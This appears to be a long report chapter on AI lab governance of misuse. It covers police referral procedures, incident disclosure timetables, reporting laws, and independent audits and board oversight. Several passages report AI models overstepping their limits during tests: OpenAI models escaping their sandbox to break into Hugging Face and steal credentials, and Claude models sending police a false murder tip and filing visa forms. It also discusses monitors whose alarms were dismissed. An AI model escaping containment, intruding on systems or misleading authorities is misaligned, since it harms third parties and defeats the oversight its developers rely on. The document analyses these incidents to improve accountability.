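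The duty to report child sexual abuse material is hard to use as a model for reporting threats. A reviewer who finds an illegal image has usually found the offence itself, but deciding whether to report a threat requires predicting what someone will do.

A badly written duty could reproduce the errors in the formula. If a company pays a heavy fine for every attacker it misses and nothing for needless referrals, it will report almost everyone, and the police will have less time for each report. A better law would penalise a company for failing to follow a sound, published procedure, but not for guessing wrong after following it. It would also protect the user by limiting what the police may do with a report that proves unfounded. Companies could then be honest about uncertain cases.

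### A procedure for referrals

The invented user in the earlier example asked a chatbot about a former employer's building, the guards' shifts and a manager's habits, but never mentioned a weapon or a date. The following procedure would give the manager some protection without having the lab report every angry ex-employee to the police.

1. **Written criteria.** The company lists the signs that raise or lower the risk, such as a named target, access to weapons, knowledge of someone's routine and previous violence. No single sign is essential. The reviewer also writes down a rough probability. In this case she might put it at 2%, because the user knows so much about one person's movements, and with a threshold of 1% she recommends a referral.

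2. **A named decider.** One person on duty holds the decision right, and that person's name goes in the file together with the name of the second trained person who reviewed the case. Lawyers and public policy staff can advise the decider, but neither group can settle the case by delaying its answer.

3. **Recusal.** Anyone who knows the threatened person, manages the user's business account or helped to design the feature involved takes no part. If the user has threatened the company or its staff, a threat specialist from outside the company decides, using the same criteria as for everyone else. If an attack may be only hours away, the duty officer calls the police first and the specialist reviews the decision the next day.

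4. **A time limit.** The clock starts when the software flags the messages, and it runs through weekends. The company might allow one hour for a threat that someone could carry out that day and 24 hours for the rest. If time runs out, the reviewer's recommendation stands. Under this rule, a threat that the software flagged on a Friday afternoon would reach the police by Saturday afternoon at the latest.

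5. **A record of dissent.** Everyone who took part writes a sentence or two on what they recommended and why, before learning the outcome. Like a log of stopped studies, this record could help the company as well as plaintiffs. If Kwon is right about Tumbler Ridge, a signed note from June 2025 naming the decider and the reasons would be far more persuasive than his denial a year later.

6. **Review of cases not referred.** Every quarter, people who don't work for the decider reread a random sample of the dismissed cases and all those in which someone dissented. From the random sample they estimate how many threats the company missed. They also ask the police what came of a sample of the referrals, so that the company learns about its needless reports. Whenever the criteria change, they should apply the new version to old cases, starting with users whom the company banned for violence within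 the past year. At OpenAI, that search would have included the account from June 2025.

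## Deciding what to tell regulators, other companies and the public

A referral usually concerns one user, while disclosure can concern hundreds of victims and often reveals a mistake by the company. The company is usually the first to know what happened, and sometimes the only one, so outsiders usually can't act until it tells them.

### Who needs to know

Victims gain the most from hearing early. Someone who learns today that a scammer has her bank details can call her bank tonight. If she found out in six months, her money would already be gone. She needs to know what the scammer has and what to do about it, but not how the scam worked.

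Other companies need the technical details, especially indicators of compromise, which are traces such as web addresses and file fingerprints that they can search their own records for. Even a general account can help. After OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its models had broken into another company's systems, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test runs. It found that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations, and that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed at the time, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*.

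Labs also share some information privately. OpenAI said in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it uses incident reports from other organisations and shares insights with other labs. Its example, targeted phishing, came from a passage about defending its own systems, so it doesn't show how much the labs tell each other about fraud against the public.

Regulators can compare reports from companies that don't talk to each other, and order repairs. They can also learn from near misses. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows what failed once.

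Investors need to know about events that could change the value of their shares, and they should all hear at the same time, because anyone who heard early could sell to someone who hadn't. The public can seldom act urgently on the news, but people can stop using a product, demand a law or ask why the company took so long to tell them.

### Good and bad reasons to wait

An open investigation can justify a short delay in disclosure. Suppose a gang robs 12 people a day through three accounts that investigators have found. If the investigators watch the accounts for five days, 60 more people lose money. The delay is worth it if it leads them to other accounts that the gang would have used to rob 300 people. But if they learn nothing new after five days, they have no reason to keep watching for thirty. While they watch, they could quietly warn the victims' banks.

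Protecting privacy is a good reason to leave out names, and preventing copycats is a good reason to leave out a method until engineers have blocked it, but neither is usually a reason to say nothing. On 21 July 2026, for example, OpenAI said its models had exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software, but it didn't name the product until a week later, after reporting the flaw to the developer.

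Legal exposure is mainly the company's concern. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which helps a plaintiff or prosecutor. The risk may grow, since several US senators want civil and criminal liability for the makers of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

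The public does have some interest in limiting this risk, because a company that pays heavily for every incident it reports has a reason to look less hard for them. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software company Emergent, describes one attempt. In November 2026, a White House task force reportedly advised federal agencies to limit, for 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that report incidents. Such advice wouldn't stop victims from suing.

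A company can test its reasons for secrecy by writing down which fact it is withholding, from whom, and until what date. It can usually specify all three if it is protecting an investigation, but usually not if it fears a lawsuit, because almost any fact might help a plaintiff, possibly for years.

### What the threat reports contain

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on people who misused their models, and Microsoft covers the subject in a broader annual report on digital threats. A typical case study describes who the offenders appear to be, what they asked the model to do, and how the company stopped them. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) gives offenders its own labels and estimates uplift by assessing how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of an attack.

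The companies choose which cases to publish, and outsiders never see the full list, so the companies' general conclusions are hard to check. Google concluded in January 2025 that government hackers were using its Gemini models mainly to work faster, without gaining new abilities. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion that October. A month later, Anthropic described a Chinese espionage campaign against about 30 targets in which Claude did 80–90% of the work. All three companies may be right about the cases they examined, but each was judging the danger of its own product.

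Critics complain that the reports mostly show successes. Some of this is unavoidable, since a company can't describe misuse it never noticed. But it can choose to emphasize the most flattering part of a case. OpenAI's February 2026 report included a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) led with the refusal. The same user also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a much larger set of covert operations, and knowing this is probably more useful to the people those operations targeted.

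OpenAI's October 2025 report also included a flattering comparison, estimating that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. Unlike people checking messages, scammers try to avoid detection, so OpenAI probably missed a much larger share of them, and the true ratio could be well below three.

The other main complaint is a lack of detail. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic's November 2025 espionage report for including no indicators of compromise. Without them, a company that suspected it was one of the 30 targets couldn't search its own records for the same attackers. Anthropic also had to correct the report, which at first greatly overstated how fast the attackers sent requests.

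The companies reply that they share technical details privately. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities on the espionage case. According to the AI Incident Database, an independent catalogue, the company also described sharing indicators after another case of misuse. There is a good argument for sharing privately, because attackers could use a published list to work out what to change. But private sharing mostly helps organisations that already have a relationship with the lab, which a small firm with one part-time technician is unlikely to have.

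Some of the companies have published more. In February 2026, Google published a report with indicators available to registered users of its threat intelligence service. A year earlier, Microsoft named members of a group in a court filing and accused them of using stolen customer credentials to make harmful images with its AI services. Both companies also sell security products, so detailed reports can advertise their skill as well as help defenders.

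A lab could answer much of the criticism with little effort. It could say how many cases it considered and how it chose among them, give the time between the first misuse and the ban for each one, and include at least one case that it caught late. It could also release the indicators to everyone after 30 days, when the attackers have probably changed their methods but other companies can still search old records.

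Labs publish some of their failures, though usually in documents other than threat reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such disclosure, in which Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. Threat reports would be more convincing if labs were as candid in them about users.

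### When the lab's own model causes the incident

In a threat report, an AI lab describes its investigation of other people's wrongdoing. When its own model does something harmful during a test, the lab is investigating its own conduct, and it also holds most of the evidence. Some of the reasons to delay disclosure are weaker in this case, because no user's privacy is at stake and there is no criminal who might escape. The lab may still need time to work out what happened and to let another company fix a flaw.

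OpenAI faced this situation in July 2026, when models it was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic faced it that autumn, when it found that Claude models it was testing had submitted forms on government websites. One had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and another had filed incomplete visa applications with the State Department.

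| | Hugging Face | Philadelphia police | State Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | 11–13 July | 18 July | May and August |
| Lab discovers its model's role | 20 July | 28 September | Late September |
| Lab tells the victim | 20 July | 7 October | 8 October |
| Lab tells the public | 21 July | 9 October | 9 October |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's own models had left behind. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

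Tom's Hardware criticised OpenAI for taking ten days to tell Hugging Face. Nearly all of that time passed before OpenAI knew what had happened, so the criticism applies more to its monitoring than to its disclosure. Once it understood, it acted quickly and published preliminary findings instead of waiting for complete ones.

Those findings made the company look better than the later ones. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. Five weeks later, OpenAI added in its technical report that a monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Staff had traced the activity to the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI may not have connected the June alarm with the break-in by 21 July. But anyone who read only the first announcement would have thought the monitoring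 had worked. An early notice should therefore list what the company hasn't yet checked.

People in the industry soon asked for more information. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions about the incident on 23 July. The next day a spokesperson promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI added details on 28 and 29 July and published the report on 26 August. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still had not disclosed everything.

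Lawyers had an important part in the investigation. OpenAI's technical report describes the security firm CrowdStrike as one of the experts hired to help the company's outside lawyers. Companies often hire experts this way because it may let them keep the experts' work confidential in a lawsuit. OpenAI also let two outside safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the models' behaviour and publish their own findings, so the public didn't have to rely entirely on an account the company's lawyers had helped prepare.

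The models had also used accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI said in July that it was notifying the owners of those services directly. Its August report named one of the services, Modal, but called another only "Organization 1". Organization 1's customers therefore can't tell that the report concerns a service they use, although the investigation found no wider damage there.

An Anthropic AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false murder tip, and Anthropic warned them 81 days later. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip. The nine days it then took to warn the police are harder to excuse, because a short message would have been enough to tell detectives to ignore the tip. The police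 website had marked it as spam, and nobody investigated it.

Anthropic may have spent those days looking for similar incidents so that it could report them together. That would have given the public a fuller account, but each agency needed to hear only about its own website. A lab can warn each victim on the day it finds the incident and publish the whole list later.

Anthropic didn't name the agencies in its public report because some of them asked it not to, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. A victim's wish for anonymity deserves respect, but a public agency also answers to citizens who may want to know how well its website is protected. The Philadelphia police and the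 State Department confirmed their involvement within a day.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, the task force that later gave the advice on liability, reacted on 9 October by telling AI companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and said this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) noted that the task force didn't explain what would happen to a company that didn't disclose an incident.

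Members of Congress had already found it hard to get complete answers. After Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins from its own tests, Rep. Casar's office asked in a letter whether there had been any others and which incidents the company had reported to governments or victims. Anthropic later searched far more widely, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A first disclosure should therefore state how much the company has searched, because the number of incidents found means little to readers who don't know where the company looked.

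### What the law requires

Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose break-ins by their agents, TNW reported in August 2026. Several reporting laws already exist, but they were mostly written to address catastrophes or harm to investors.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (in force since January 2026) | A "critical safety incident", such as catastrophic harm, or loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police |
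| New York, RAISE Act (due to take effect on 1 January 2027) | A safety incident of a broadly similar kind | 72 hours | The state, through an office in its Department of Financial Services |
| European Union, AI Act (duty in force since August 2025) | A "serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models, such as a death or serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, for companies that signed the EU's code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
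| United States, Securities and Exchange Commission rules (in force since 2023) | A cybersecurity incident that is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor | Four business days after the company decides that it is material | The Commission and, through its public filings, everyone |

Under California's law, a harm is catastrophic only if it comes from certain dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge attack had fewer than 50 victims, and an ordinary shooting isn't one of the listed dangers, so the law would not have required OpenAI to report that the attacker had used ChatGPT.

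Fraud is even further from the threshold. If a gang uses a chatbot to take $400 each from 5,000 pensioners, the total loss is $2 million, or one five-hundredth of the $1 billion in California's definition. Under the EU's rules, a lawyer could argue either that this is serious harm to property or that 5,000 small losses don't qualify. Investors in a company with billions of dollars in revenue probably wouldn't consider the fraud important, and the gang hasn't broken into the company's systems. The lab may therefore never have to tell a regulator.

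The Hugging Face incident also fits these laws badly. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. California's law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's models were being tested on hacking, so lawyers could argue over whether that exception applied. The securities rule didn't apply to OpenAI because its shares weren't publicly traded. The EU's code fits better because it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. The fit is still imperfect, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI had never sold.

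In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST and two federal security agencies drew up voluntary guidance with a more suitable definition. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near misses, so the June alarm at OpenAI might have qualified. But according to Hoefer, it leaves out actions that an attacker directs. It is therefore less helpful for misuse than for harm that a lab's model causes on its own.

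Secrecy limits what these laws do for the public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and starting in 2027 its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous annual summaries. This protects trade secrets and should make companies more candid. But a victim who wants to know what happened to her still has to hear it from the company.

The deadlines also leave room for delay. The securities rule's four-business-day deadline starts only when the company decides that an incident is material. The company has to decide without unreasonable delay, but an executive who doesn't want to reach that conclusion can ask for another analysis. A deadline that starts when an employee first sees convincing evidence is harder to postpone.

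### A written procedure for a body with two duties

The US government has a similar conflict when one of its agencies finds an unknown flaw in widely used software. Telling the manufacturer makes everyone safer, but keeping the flaw secret lets US spies and police use it to break into the computers of hostile governments and criminals. In 2017 the White House published the rules of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which let outsiders see how the government is supposed to choose.

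The agency that finds the flaw submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat informs the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to say whether the flaw affects their work and whether they agree with the recommendation. If they disagree, their experts have another seven business days to look for a compromise.

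A board from about ten departments and agencies, including the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security and intelligence agencies, then decides whether to disclose the flaw. It decides by majority vote if necessary, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The board considers how many people use the software, how likely someone else is to discover the flaw, and how much the government would gain by exploiting it. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it must reconsider every year.

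A lab could copy several parts of this procedure. It sets deadlines, requires a written recommendation, and gives a vote to people who lose nothing from disclosure. Any decision to stay silent also expires unless somebody renews it, whereas at most companies nobody has to justify keeping an incident secret for a second year.

The process has weaknesses that a lab shouldn't copy. The NSA runs the secretariat, but it is one of the agencies that gain most from keeping flaws secret. A lab would make the same mistake if its public policy team ran its disclosure committee. Some flaws never enter the process, for example when an agreement with a foreign partner or a private supplier forbids disclosure. A lab could create a similar loophole by promising confidentiality to a large customer.

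Outsiders also can't judge the results. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year but didn't say how many it had kept.

Keeping a security flaw secret can lead to serious harm. The NSA reportedly used one in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. It warned Microsoft in early 2017, apparently after learning that someone had stolen the tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a fix in March. In May, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to infect computers whose owners hadn't installed the fix, including many in British hospitals. A lab that knows a way past its own filters takes a similar risk, because someone else may find it while the lab is deciding whether to tell anyone.

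### A timetable for one invented incident

At 9 a.m. on a Monday, an investigator at a large, publicly traded AI company discovers that a gang has used the company's chatbot for six weeks to pose as the fraud departments of two banks. About 900 people have lost an average of $700 each, or $630,000 in total. A filter should have caught the gang's scripts, but an engineer had switched it off for a test and forgotten to switch it back on. The gang also used a rival lab's model.

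The case involves both misuse by outsiders and a mistake by the company. Public policy staff might prefer to publish a story about the company catching a gang, and lawyers might prefer not to mention the filter. If the company has written a disclosure timetable in advance, nobody has to persuade either group while the gang is still robbing people.

| Deadline | Who hears | What they learn | Acceptable reason to wait |
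|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 11 a.m. | Head of the misuse unit, security team, chair of the board committee | The fraud, the missing filter and what nobody has checked yet | None |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Both banks and the rival lab | Phone numbers, account details and the gang's scripts | None |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Known victims, through their banks | What happened and how to try to recover their money | A written police request, for up to seven days |
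| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Regulators, even if no law clearly requires a report | A first account, including the filter | None |
| Four business days after a finding that the incident is material | Investors and the public at once | The incident and its likely effect on the company | A decision by the US Attorney General that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety |
| Day 14 | The public | Number of victims, duration, total losses and the mistake with the filter | Details of the method, until engineers have blocked it |
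| Day 90 | The public | The full timeline, technical indicators and every delay | Names of victims and innocent users |

The company tells the banks early because they can block payments. The gang robs about 21 people a day, so each day without a warning costs the next victims roughly $15,000 in total. The company should close the gang's accounts on Monday unless the police want to watch them. Closing them won't stop the gang from using the rival lab's model or scripts it has already saved. The duty officer decides separately whether to refer the case to the police, within the time limits for that decision.

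The finance chief and a lawyer should record by Tuesday evening whether the incident is material, and why. They will probably decide that $630,000 is too little to matter to investors. The other deadlines still apply, because the victims' losses are the same however rich the company is.

Anyone who wants to delay a step must fill in a short form naming the fact, the audience, the reason and the new date. Two people decide whether to allow the delay, and neither may manage the engineer who forgot the filter or work in public policy. Lawyers can correct errors and remove legally protected information, but if they haven't finished by the deadline, the notice goes out with the disputed sentence marked as unconfirmed.

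A company with 150 staff could use the same deadlines. Its outside law firm could check the notices, and a director who doesn't work for the company could take the place of the board committee. The report it publishes on day 90 could be two pages long, while the larger company might need fifty.

The report on day 90 should list each delay, the reason for it, and the name or job title of the person who asked for it. If the public policy team wanted another week because a Senate hearing was coming up, readers will see that. The team's colleagues will see it too, which may make them more hesitant to ask for delays.

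## Giving the team a check that management cannot easily remove

A company can write good rules on counting, referral and disclosure, then repeal them after a bad quarter or a change of owner. On the day he took control of Twitter, Elon Musk dismissed the executive who had protected its trust and safety team. The strength of a check therefore depends partly on how many people would have to agree to remove it. A chief executive acting alone can cancel an internal rule, but abolishing a board committee takes a vote of the directors, and breaking a promise to a state attorney general may lead to a court case.

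### What makes a check independent

Suppose the general counsel of an AI lab hires an auditor to find out whether the lab refers too few violent users to the police. The general counsel set the threshold for referrals, chose the auditor and can end the contract, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient. The auditor reads only the cases the lab referred, so it can't find any the lab missed. The report goes only to the general counsel, and no one has to change the threshold even if the auditor concludes that it is too high.

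An outsider can judge a check by asking who appoints, pays and dismisses the people who run it, what they may see, whom they may tell, and whether they can stop a decision. Control over pay and dismissal matters most, because people who fear for their jobs may not use their other powers. The power to stop a decision isn't always desirable, because an auditor who approves every product launch shares responsibility for it and would later have to judge her own work. It is usually better for auditors to examine and report, and for a board committee to order a halt.

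Internal audit is the oldest of these checks inside companies. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) trace it to the 1930s and note that it is now standard at listed companies and banks. They divide its possible work at an AI lab into three levels. Auditors can test the model, for example whether its filters block scams. They can test the systems around the model, such as whether an alert reaches a person who acts on it. They can also examine governance, including who may overrule an investigator. Governance audits cost the least and stay accurate the longest, since a company changes its chain of command less often than its models. They are also the most likely to find a conflict of interest.

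| Check | Who should appoint, pay and dismiss it | What it should see | Whom it should be free to tell | What it should be able to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | A board committee | All records and staff | The committee | Nothing |
| Board committee | Shareholders, a foundation or a trust | Whatever it asks for, through its own staff | Regulators and the public | Launches, and the dismissal of the misuse unit's head |
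| Outside auditor | A central pool or the board committee | Records and staff within the agreed scope | The board, regulators and, in summary, the public | Nothing, but it can refuse to endorse a claim |
| Protected channel for staff | A director who isn't an employee | Whatever the employee reports | The committee and the authorities | Retaliation, until someone has reviewed the case |

### Evidence from pollution, banking and nuclear power

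The best experiment on auditors' independence took place in Gujarat, a state in western India. Highly polluting factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) worked with the regulator to randomly divide 473 factories into two groups. One group kept hiring auditors as before. For the other, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also tied these auditors' pay to accuracy.

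Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for soot and dust. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. The factories they visited also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from choosing more honest people.

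This is strong evidence that auditors respond to who chooses and pays them. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. An AI lab that only moved its auditor's fee to a central pool might get a much smaller effect. Nobody can directly measure how many scams a chatbot assists the way engineers can measure a factory's emissions with a probe in its chimney. Running imitation scams through the product is probably the closest equivalent to the engineers' visits. The factories also had a regulator that could punish them for a bad reading, which a lab often doesn't have for ordinary misuse.

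Banks provide evidence on risk officers inside a company. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored large American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was among its five best-paid executives or had pay closer to the chief executive's, or if its board's risk committee had more experienced members or met more often. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, a lower risk of extreme losses and better returns.

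Nobody assigned risk officers to banks at random, so cautious directors may have both hired strong risk officers and avoided bad loans. The bank study adjusted for many differences between banks but couldn't measure caution. A risk officer who stops a bad loan also saves the bank money, and shareholders may eventually thank her, whereas an investigator who stops a fraud against pensioners saves the lab almost nothing. The study is therefore a better guide to protecting a lab from a ruinous accident than to protecting the public from the lab's customers. It still suggests that rank matters as well as distance from management, so the head of a misuse unit needs a senior title and access to senior meetings, even if her pay is a fixed salary.

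Governments have sometimes dealt with the same conflict by splitting an agency. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors until Congress abolished it in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and another agency took over research and development. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator.

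The split removed an instruction to promote the industry, but many of the staff moved across and kept their habits. A lab that creates an independent misuse unit from its existing employees should expect old habits to persist for a few years too. The separation will also be weaker than the one Congress achieved, because the unit's money still comes from selling the product.

### What independence costs

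An independent reviewer may see less, because staff are careful around outsiders. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists self-censorship among the risks, but also cites research in which employees told reviewers things they hadn't told senior management. Outside access also creates security risks. The paper cites a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In misuse work, outside access also intrudes on users' privacy.

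Companies can reduce these risks by letting reviewers read sensitive files on site and logging what they open. Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief audit executive, employed by the lab, hire outside specialists for particular jobs. The executive can handle secrets that no contractor should see. But she also has social ties to the people she audits, so the board committee needs to meet her without managers in the room.

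A slow check is a bigger problem at an AI lab than at a bank. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so an auditor who visits once a year would miss two or three releases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that every audit finding should state the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when they change. If a lab replaced a filter that an auditor had tested in March, it could no longer quote the March result. An hour can matter in a police referral, so the auditor should check those decisions afterwards, for example by rereading 50 a month.

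Management can also ignore a check. The least demanding review that Homewood and colleagues describe relies on documents such as public statements and organisation charts, never delays a launch, whatever it finds, and ends with an announcement that a review took place. A company could undergo such a review every year without changing anything. To prevent this, the board committee should require a written answer to each finding within 30 days and keep a list of those still open. If auditors have made 40 recommendations and 12 are more than six months overdue, the committee can ask the responsible managers why and consider their answers when it sets their bonuses.

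Outside auditors hired by the lab have the same weakness as the auditors in Gujarat. Suppose an auditor charges $500,000 a year and expects to keep the client for six years, so the relationship is worth $3 million. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client from 10% to 40%, writing it costs the auditor $900,000 on average. If a central pool assigns auditors at random, a harsh report costs the auditor nothing, even if the lab still dislikes bad news.

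Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard contract terms and wait before moving between auditing and the companies they audit. They also propose a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, and urge research into other ways of paying auditors. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024, now works at an organisation that promotes such audits, and several of his co-authors work for groups that assess models. They would gain from more auditing, so their claims about demand need close scrutiny, but this is hardly a reason to reject rules that would restrict auditors.

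Random assignment would be difficult at first because few organisations can examine a frontier lab, and some of them already work for its rivals. Until there are more, a lab could give its auditor a three-year contract that only the board committee can end, and only if it publishes its reasons. The auditor would still want a renewal in the third year, so the lab should rule out renewal from the start.

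### What the labs have written down

By the end of 2025, few labs had promised much of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies that 12 companies had published on catastrophic risk, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic). The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. Many of the policies did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto.

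These scores rate written policies, so a company can lose points for not mentioning an excellent audit department, or gain them for describing one that doesn't exist. The policies also concern catastrophes, so a perfect score would be little evidence of how well a lab handles stalking or fraud. Still, governance was the area where companies fell furthest behind their best peers. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would reach 75% for governance, against a median of 20%. Lack of knowledge is therefore a poor excuse, since most of what is missing already appears in at least one competitor's policy.

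California may be giving companies a reason to promise less in their published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that a lab can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. A lawyer who wants to avoid fines will prefer "may consider an audit" to "will hold an audit every June". The European Union's code of practice handles this better because it requires signatories to make someone responsible for checking their risk management and reporting the results to the board.

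Anthropic scored 75% on the risk officer measure, far above the others. Its risk officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, so the best-documented risk officer in the industry shared responsibility for building the models. His knowledge helps, and a co-founder is hard to push aside. But he would fail the test of pay, because his wealth depends heavily on the company whose risks he judges.

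### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's strongest internal check is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under an agreement OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, the committee can require safety measures and halt a model's release, even when the company's own thresholds would permit the release. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' profits. OpenAI made these promises so that the attorney general wouldn't oppose its restructuring, and it can't quietly drop them as it might an internal rule.

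The committee does less well on appointments. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of the restructuring, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the agreement's deadline for adding another director who isn't on the company's board. The critics think the same people can't put the mission first while also seeking a higher valuation. The agreement addresses this by specifying which interest those directors must serve on safety. This helps if someone takes them to court, but it doesn't change who nominated them or what else they want for the company.

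The *Report Card* is a campaigning document and needs to be read with some care. It claims that OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team just before the Hugging Face attack, but the reported dates put the disputed change about two weeks after it. It is more persuasive when it questions whether the Foundation has given the committee enough staff and money, as the agreement requires. Part-time directors without their own investigators learn mostly what managers choose to tell them. A good test would be whether the committee can send someone to read the logs of an incident without first asking the head of research.

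The power to halt a release also does little to help with most misuse decisions. It wouldn't have helped the reviewers who wanted to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, because they were arguing about one user of a product already on sale. The committee could help in such cases by approving the abuse investigators' budget, or by hearing from them directly when their managers overrule them.

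Anthropic relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees generally elect most of the directors but have no stake in the company. Its arrangements for pay and appointment are better than those of a board that chooses its own successors. But the trustees act through the directors, who act through the chief executive. If a sales manager persuaded the Safeguards team to leave a fraudulent customer's account open, the trustees probably wouldn't hear about it, and replacing a director would be a poor way to correct the decision.

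The trust can also lose its powers. Anthropic said when it introduced the trust in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change those powers without the trustees' consent. Anyone judging the trust now would need to know what the current charter says about this, including how large the majority must be, and how many votes the founders and biggest investors hold between them. The listing makes the question more urgent because it brought in shareholders who may care only about the share price, though it could also make a hostile supermajority harder to assemble if the votes are spread among many more people.

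A company listed on an American stock exchange must have an audit committee of independent directors. Anthropic could ask this committee, which usually oversees the accounts, to also set the misuse team's budget and receive internal audit's reports on referrals. That would cost little and would let the investigators reach the board without going through the executives responsible for revenue.

### When staff object

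Employees are at the lab every day, so they can learn of problems before visiting auditors and directors do. About a dozen people at OpenAI argued over the Tumbler Ridge account months before any outsider knew it existed. A protected channel lets such employees bypass their managers without losing their jobs.

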